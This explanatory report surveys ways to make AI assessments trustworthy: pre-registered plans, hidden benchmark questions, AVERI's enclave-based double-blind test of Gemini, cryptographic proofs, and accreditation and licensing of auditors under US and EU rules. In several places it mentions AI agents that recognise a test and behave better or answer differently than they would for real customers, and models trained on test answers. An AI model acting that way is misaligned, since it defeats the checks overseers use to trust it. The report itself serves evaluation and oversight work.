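Goldman expects shared influences to be common among people in the same line of work, even when they never copy each other. A shop can look for signs of shared influence by asking whether the second assessor wrote its own tasks, built its own software and used a different AI grader. Two audit firms that both depend on AIUC's hostile scenarios would show such signs.

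### Plans fixed in advance and tests repeated by others

An assessor can make its result easier to check by publishing a plan before the test, a practice called pre-registration. The plan states the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the passing score. The assessor then has to report the result, whatever it is.

Committing to a scoring rule before seeing the results protects against choices that look innocent individually. Suppose an evaluator can pick among five reasonable scoring rules after seeing the results, and an unsound agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing under each. If the five were independent, the agent would have a 23 per cent chance of passing under at least one. Similar rules would usually give similar answers, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

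An evaluator can pre-register questions without publishing them by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file. Changing one comma changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the evaluator later shows the file to a court or another assessor, they can check it against the published hash to confirm that nobody has altered the questions since.

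Some of the best evidence that such rules matter comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease, all with funding from the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Around that time, researchers had to start registering in advance what they would measure, and only two of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit. Other changes may have contributed, such as better ordinary care leaving less room for new treatments to help, but the drop is very large.

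A vendor can still register 27 plans in different places and mention only one, so readers need a single register that lists them all. A registered plan also doesn't prove that the assessor followed it, which is a good reason for another team to repeat the test.

Repeating work often fails to reproduce the original result. Psychologists who repeated 100 published studies reported in 2015 that 97 per cent of the originals had statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, because conditions differed and chance affects both attempts. The same caution applies to agents. If a second team tests the returns agent on 400 fresh complaints and gets 90 per cent instead of 93, chance could easily explain the gap, but a score of 87 per cent would be hard to explain that way.

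The second team has to test the same agent, which is difficult if the vendor has updated it. The team should also change some of the test, because rerunning the same tasks with the same grader can expose invented or miscopied results but will reproduce any fault in the test. For example, an agent that did nothing would have scored 38 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks for both teams. New tasks that test the same ability give a better check, though a different score may then come from the tasks rather than the agent. Few people currently do either kind of check, and for nearly all pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation has reported a result.

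### Questions hidden from developers

Registering a plan or repeating a test doesn't help if the model has already trained on the answers. To prevent that, someone else has to keep the questions from developers and run the test for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), organisations contribute unpublished data and a task to perform on it, and developers volunteer their models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

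Owners of data who take part find out how well leading models do on their problem without building a test themselves, and developers find out how their models compare with rivals on the same questions. A trade association of furniture shops, for example, could in principle contribute a few thousand old complaints. But the programme started with just three tasks and the results of one model. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists the subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all three tasks involve analysing images. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

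A reader no longer has to trust the developer about contamination, but must trust NIST to guard the data and run the tests properly. That is easier, because NIST doesn't sell AI models. Since the programme is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad score can choose not to take part. Every published score also reveals a little about the hidden data, so a developer that could enter many versions might find one that happens to suit the questions without seeing them. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and add that a result is not an endorsement.

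### AVERI's test of Gemini

NIST's arrangement needs a host that both sides trust. In the summer of 2026 AVERI, the institute that Brundage co-founded, tried a method meant to need much less trust. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using a setup designed to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from AVERI.

Normally, either the evaluator has to show the developer the questions or the developer has to hand over the model's weights. An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary interface sends the questions in readable form and has to trust the developer to keep its promise not to store them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the test, know of no case in which a developer of a leading model handed over the weights so that an outsider could protect a benchmark.

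AVERI and Google instead used an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its owner should be unable to read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. It also uses a secret from the factory to sign a hash of the software that the enclave is running. This signed statement is called an attestation. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. If the software is public, an outsider can build it, calculate its hash and check it against the one in the attestation.

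This protects a customer from a dishonest cloud company, but AVERI and Google also needed protection from each other. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure of seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
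3. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real code and secret material, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a program confirms that they use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
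7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Reviewing blacked-out code works because even very secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers. The order and combination of these operations may be valuable, but a single multiplication reveals nothing secret and can't send a message to anyone.

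AVERI used questions from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered topics such as cyberattacks, violent crime, and chemical and biological weapons. According to the newsletter MINT, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI took no payment, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on the same model with its own questions.

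The software that coordinated all this, PySyft, comes from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK institute. The rehearsal used a public model and public data, so there were no secrets to protect. OpenMined has received funding from Google, but this matters less than it would for an ordinary assessor because anyone can read PySyft's code.

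### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The test fell short of the procedure in several ways, which Trask and colleagues disclose. Gemini's code depended on some of Google's own components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted that it therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to the agreed list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, so they can't fully confirm what its hash stands for. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report.

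Google was therefore the developer under test, the owner of the computer and part of the system for verifying it. This was far from the ideal, in which a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire to cheat. Even so, somebody at Google would probably have had to tamper with the system on purpose to get the questions into Google's training data, whereas with an ordinary interface one forgotten log could have been enough.

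The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD chips. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which data centres restrict, but here Google owned the data centre and so had that access.

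AVERI also could not tell by looking whether the weights in the enclave were the ones that Google's customers use. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes running the test in protected hardware so that users can verify that they are dealing with the model that passed. The developer would presumably have to serve its customers from protected hardware as well.

The public can't verify the result, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and nobody published a score. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. An attestation is convincing to whoever checks it, but everyone else has to trust what AVERI and Google say.

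The method could become routine if it gets easier to use. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not from this test. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. Flash-Lite is a small model that ran on a single NVIDIA chip, whereas the largest models would need many enclaves linked together. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum expect the method to matter most for very sensitive tests, such as those of cyberattack skills.

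*Auditor in a box* suggests putting the assessor in the enclave too. A language model with public weights would carry out agreed checks there on a developer's confidential records, without any person seeing them. This brings back the regress in a milder form, since somebody still has to assess the AI assessor. But anyone could download the same model and test how often it misses a planted fault, which nobody can do with a human auditor.

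### Proofs that need no special hardware

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave a particular answer, and it does not require trust in a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash. For each question, the developer supplies the answer and a proof, a string of numbers that anyone can check against the commitment. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof because it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer gives away.

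It may seem impossible to check a calculation without either repeating it or trusting someone, but a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer states that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, and tests whether:

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

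This takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. The two sides always match if *C* is right and differ at least half the time if it is wrong anywhere, so the chance that an error passes 20 such checks undetected is less than one in a million. Modern proofs extend the idea to the model's whole calculation and keep the matrices hidden.

Such a proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, probably thousands of times as long as the pass itself. At that rate, proving a single pass for each of the vendor's 400 complaints would take 100 hours. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one pass through a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours to prove. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would have to be enormously faster to compete with an enclave.

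Spot checks reduce the number of answers that need proof. The developer commits to all 400 answers before the checker chooses 40 at random for proof. If the developer faked a tenth of the answers, the checker will catch at least one fake about 99 per cent of the time.

A proof of this kind covers the model's calculation but not the tools around it, so it can't show that the payment system sent the right sum. It also doesn't show that customers get the same model, unless the developer also provides proofs for the answers customers receive. An agent that recognises a test may give an answer with a valid proof that it wouldn't give a real customer.

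### Whether anyone asked the right question

Even if the returns vendor registered its plan, hid its questions and proved every answer, a shop might learn very little from the 93 per cent score if the test complaints were unlike those the shop receives. Cryptography cannot establish whether the questions are good ones, so somebody who knows the work has to read them and decide.

Hidden questions make results harder for outsiders to verify, and *TRUCE* (2024) raises the problem of how anyone can audit the quality of a private benchmark. An AI agent found major faults in about a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks, which was possible only because it could read the tasks. AILuminate's question writers worked under strict secrecy, and even the MLCommons working groups that set the benchmark's criteria generally didn't see the questions. AVERI had people in those groups, so it helped write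 the criteria it later used to grade Gemini. Its involvement isn't necessarily a fault, because AVERI knew the criteria well, but it gives outsiders a reason to want a second opinion on them.

MLCommons could partly remedy this by publishing old questions for anyone to criticise, except those that might help a criminal, since it keeps others in reserve to replace them. It could also let a rival group read the current questions in confidence. The rival might miss the same problems MLCommons did, but it would have no reason to soften its criticism of any others it found.

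Even a good question may not be the one a particular reader needs answered. Singapore's institute wrote its own set to test for harmful content in Singapore's context, which a general benchmark might overlook. A furniture retailer could not learn from the institute's questions or AVERI's whether an agent built on Gemini can process refunds.

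## Accreditation and public oversight of assessors

A furniture retailer can't tell whether a certifier's staff are competent, and couldn't make them improve if they weren't. Fields older than AI assessment leave this oversight to institutions. Accreditation bodies examine certifiers before and after they start work, and in the United States a public board inspects the audits of listed companies. People who want to regulate AI assessors have drawn on both models.

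### What an accreditation body examines

In the UK the national accreditation body is UKAS, a non-profit company that the government recognises for this purpose. Suppose a certifier wants accreditation to issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The certifier applies for that particular kind of work. UKAS compares its procedures with ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for those that certify AI management.
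2. UKAS assessors visit the certifier's office. They read the files of finished audits, check the auditors' qualifications, and ask how the certifier keeps its sales staff away from its decisions.
3. The assessors go with one of the certifier's auditors to a client and watch the audit.
4. If UKAS is satisfied, it publishes what the certifier may certify. International rules require it to check again at least every two years and to repeat the full assessment within five.
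5. Accreditors from other countries examine UKAS itself, usually every four years, and watch its assessors at work.

Accreditors that pass this peer review recognise one another's decisions, so a buyer in Germany can rely on a certificate from a British certifier. The chain of oversight ends with accreditors vouching for one another. Their endorsements have some value because the accreditors have watched one another work, but they also share an interest in keeping the agreement going.

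An accreditor may not certify products or sell advice. AIUC, by contrast, approves the auditors for its own certificate. EU law also allows each member state only one accreditor, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other states. In the United States several accreditors compete, so a certifier that one refuses can try another.

Accreditation is better evidence that a certifier can do good work than that it routinely does. An auditor has a strong reason to be thorough while a UKAS assessor is watching, much as an AI agent may behave better when it recognises a test. Official approval didn't prevent one of Europe's worst certification failures. For most of the 2000s, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a state-approved German certifier, kept approving its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance,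 and PIP's staff hid the evidence. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits or test the devices unless there were signs of a problem. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory for such products.

Laboratories face a tougher check, because to stay accredited they normally have to analyse samples that an organiser also sends to other laboratories, which shows whose results are off. An overseer could test AI assessors the same way by sending them unsound agents disguised as ordinary products. Five such agents would be enough to tell apart the strict and lax assessors in the earlier example, who pass 10 and 95 per cent of unsound agents respectively. The lax assessor would pass at least three of the five 99.9 per cent of the time, and the strict one less than 1 per cent of the time. The hard part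 would be building unsound agents that the assessors didn't recognise as a test.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Starting in the late 1970s, the large American audit firms reviewed one another's work for decades, and none ever failed a review. One of the five largest, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, which used partnerships run by its own executives to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

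Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A few weeks later Enron's auditor, Andersen, published a favourable review of its audit practice by its rival Deloitte, which had not examined the Enron audit. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

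The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits, and can fine firms or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants. A compulsory levy on listed companies pays for most of the board's work, so audit firms can't cut off its funding.

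The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick particular audits, mostly those they consider risky and some at random. They read the auditors' working papers and question the team, looking for conclusions without enough evidence behind them. The public report lists these faults without naming the clients. Criticisms of a firm's general quality control stay unpublished if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

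Inspections work only if firms can't prepare the files in advance. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff who got hold of confidential lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection, and its partners improved the paperwork for those audits. This made the inspections a less reliable measure of KPMG's usual work, just as a benchmark is a less reliable measure of a model's ability when the model has trained on the test questions. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over its use of the lists and over cheating in internal training exams.

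### Whether inspection improves audits

PCAOB inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The inspectors tend to choose risky audits, and they look for different things each year, so these figures don't show how good audits are in general or whether they are improving.

Better evidence comes from comparing auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. Some governments, including China's, long refused to let American inspectors examine local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than those that were not. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Inspections also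 reached different firms at different times, which Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used in a 2020 study to measure their effect. They found that investors reacted more strongly to news about a company's profits once its auditor came under the inspection system, presumably because they found the figures more believable.

Neither study directly measured whether accounts became more accurate, and auditors might have given more warnings simply to protect themselves. But the two results are consistent with each other, and it is hard to see why investors would trust inspected auditors more if those auditors had only become more cautious.

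Inspection may also drive bad firms away. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reforms, and that on average they were worse than the firms that stayed. Their exit left companies with fewer auditors to choose from, in a market that had already shrunk from five large firms to four. But Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman reported in 2010 that companies did not seem to use inspection reports when choosing an auditor, and that the public had learned more about a firm's quality from the old peer reviews.

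Inspections do little good unless someone acts on the faults they find. In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small audit firm with many listed clients, for what it called massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, had already found serious faults in the firm's audits, but it had kept working. The PCAOB's own future is also insecure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and hand its work to the SEC, although the proposal did not survive in the Senate.

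### Licensed verifiers for AI

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew on the experience of finance and other fields to recommend an oversight board for AI auditors. The board would need powers that accreditors lack, above all the power to repeat an assessor's tests on the same version of an agent. Repeating those tests is easier than repeating an audit of a company's accounts, provided somebody has kept a copy of that version. Repeating an assessment of something like a developer's safety culture is about as hard as repeating a financial audit.

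Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes a licensing scheme favoured by Fathom, which resembles one that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic published in 2023. Under the scheme, the government sets the results that AI systems must achieve and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check that they do. A developer that joins must get certification from an IVO, and in return it gets some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that fails to secure the results can lose its licence.

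Supporters of licensing verifiers like that elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable while specialists work out how to measure it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing keeps the law flexible because detailed technical standards don't have to go into the statute. If a regulator had written a fixed list of tests in 2024, several of the tests it was enforcing would have been worthless by 2026.

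Legal protection is meant to persuade developers to join a voluntary certification scheme. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original version of that California bill would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. But a certificate from a lenient verifier would have given a developer the same protection as one from a strict verifier, and would have been easier to get. Lawmakers later dropped the presumption.

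### Scholl's objection and its replies

Scholl thinks the scheme would fail the way credit ratings did before 2008, when the rating agencies also had government approval. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. He argues that verifiers will compete for clients on speed and cost, and check only the minimum that the government demands. Some buyers of AI won't mind, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

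He also doubts that a government would use its strongest penalty. The accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000 over their work for it. Enron's collapse put the audit firm Andersen out of business, but governments have since avoided destroying another large audit firm because so few are left.

Fathom, which campaigned for SB 813, gives the opposite account of competition. It expects competing verifiers to improve their methods, because the government could revoke the licence of any whose work did not hold up in practice. Whether this is enough depends on how likely a lenient verifier is to lose its licence. Suppose a verifier can make $10 million a year by being quick and lenient or $6 million by being thorough, and discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year. If *q* is the yearly chance that leniency costs it the licence, leniency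 pays as long as:

$$\frac{10}{0.10+q}>\frac{6}{0.10}$$

This holds whenever *q* is below about 6.7 per cent. If only a catastrophe would expose the verifier, and one happens every 50 years on average, *q* is about 2 per cent and Scholl is right. But if the government repeats one assessment in five, has an even chance of noticing a bad one, and revokes the licence when it does, a verifier that writes two bad reports a year has a 19 per cent chance of losing its licence that year, which is high enough to make thorough work the better choice.

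Scholl argues that assigning verifiers at random, the usual remedy, would stop developers from shopping around but would also end the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. A study of pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests a way to avoid this tradeoff, because the researchers assigned auditors at random but still paid them more for accuracy. AI verifiers could compete in the same way wherever someone can repeat the test. Scholl's objection remains strong for the risk that a model helps to cause a catastrophe, because a second assessment can't show who was right.

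He also complains that licensing can't keep technical findings out of politics, citing vaccines, whose safety has not protected them from political attack. That is true, but the objection applies equally to a government that does all the testing itself.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried compulsory audits on a small scale. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen applicants for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

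The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the tool's selection rate for a group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply with Local Law 144, though doing so might lead to a lawsuit under another law.

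In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as an applicant would. The students found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, which means that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had a report that an applicant could find.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Employers also had a reason not to publish an audit that went badly, because a published ratio could help someone sue them.

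The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcing it had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Complaints are a poor way to enforce such a law, because people who don't know that software rejected them won't complain. The fines, $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, wouldn't worry a large employer.

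New York's rules define an independent auditor as one who has not helped to develop, distribute or use the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The definition is sensible, but it didn't make the system credible, because nobody licenses the auditors or re-examines their work.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who also spoke to the station, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law demands it. New York's experience supports both views, because its law had low fines and many loopholes and produced little of even the minimum assessment it required.

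### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards, which have no legal force, "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

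The Accord leaves out nearly everything that would make the third layer credible. As the National Law Review points out, it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, which methods to use or whether anyone has to publish the results. No government body approves the auditors. The Accord's commitments also don't specify whether the assessor should be an auditor or an evaluator, who do rather different work.

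The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor hired in December may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that no deadline has been set for the auditors to finish.

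The government may do more later. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said officials weren't "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the task force is due to report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, so by about the start of February 2027.

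Audit firms have been among the first to ask for stricter rules. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest, and independent review of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would bring it business and keep out some of its competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, openly acknowledges this commercial interest and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut.

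Anyone can confirm the gap by reading a single page, so their interest matters less there than in their proposals for filling it. A rule requiring years of experience with SOC 2 would suit Schellman and A-LIGN and might exclude METR, while one requiring research on dangerous capabilities would do the opposite. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, also reflects how they already work.

### California's two laws and its expert group

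California passed two laws on AI assessors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, integrity and transparency. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what these organisations must prove about their expertise, methods and independence, and when it will suspend them. An executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom later moved the deadline for the criteria up to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

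SB 813 doesn't require developers to use a verifier. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but a verifier may still hope to win the next contract. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but isn't conclusive. This is a sensible replacement for the presumption in the original bill, because the court can consider how good the audit was.

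Late amendments removed a proposed California commission on AI standards, which would have written minimum safety standards. The state will therefore approve assessors without having decided what level of safety they should look for, so a competent and independent assessor could still apply a weak standard. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the commission's removal but still called a California scheme for verifiers premature.

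To close that gap, Newsom's expert group recommends in its 18 November report that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Hadfield, whose earlier proposal Scholl criticises, was one of the group's four members.

The group also recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them, which would meet Scholl's main objection. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR takes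 no fees from those companies, so changing who pays auditors would not by itself remove the pressure. These are only recommendations, and legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its demands grow with the developer's size:

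| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | None, but it must report how far outsiders helped to assess each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The yearly audit, and reports from a licensed verifier at least every six months |

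The yearly audit could find that a company had faithfully followed a poor framework. The licensed verifier has to judge whether the framework is good enough, and also has to assess the company's management and its response to risks it has found.

An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to explain their methods and show they were independent of the AI industry. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The report would have to describe any limits on the verifier's access. If officials thought the developer had cut too much from the public version, the under secretary could read the full text and decide whether it had.

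Several clauses are relevant to Scholl's objection. The under secretary could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report faults, and perhaps to protect themselves by reporting trivial ones. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent.

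But very large developers would still choose their own verifiers. Few companies are that large, so losing one as a client could cost a verifier much of its income. The standard is also open to argument, because under the bill a risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that, so it would be hard to prove that either had been lenient.

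The bill gives its legal protection to verifiers. If a model assessed by a licensed verifier caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be protected even then. Some protection is reasonable. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a non-profit with a few dozen staff could not take on assessments if one claim of that size might ruin it. But a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence, so deterring carelessness would depend largely on the under secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

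OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that outside testers can change how companies behave without other tools to back them up, and a paper she co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from new rivals. The paper also argues, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), that proposals from industry mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights. The FRONTIER Act does concern catastrophes, and it would not help an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool or a shop whose agent pays the wrong refunds.

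The federal bill could also displace stricter state laws. According to BillTrack50, it would override those that impose new audit, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on AI developers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Illinois's legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers. California would have little room to adopt its expert group's plan if Congress acted first.

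### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Secondary accounts describe the rule on outside evaluation inconsistently, some as a firm duty and others as an option.

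Under the Code, a qualified evaluator has relevant expertise and experience, keeps information secure and agrees to protect commercial secrets. No accreditor or licensing body confirms this, so the developer decides who qualifies. The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one is reasonable while the field is so small, but it could also reward a developer for offering terms that good evaluators refuse, such as four days of access and no right to publish. A company can also avoid the commitment by not signing the Code, as Meta did, although it must then show another way that it complies with the Act.

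Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer doesn't choose these experts, and they could repeat a test that the developer's own evaluator has already run.
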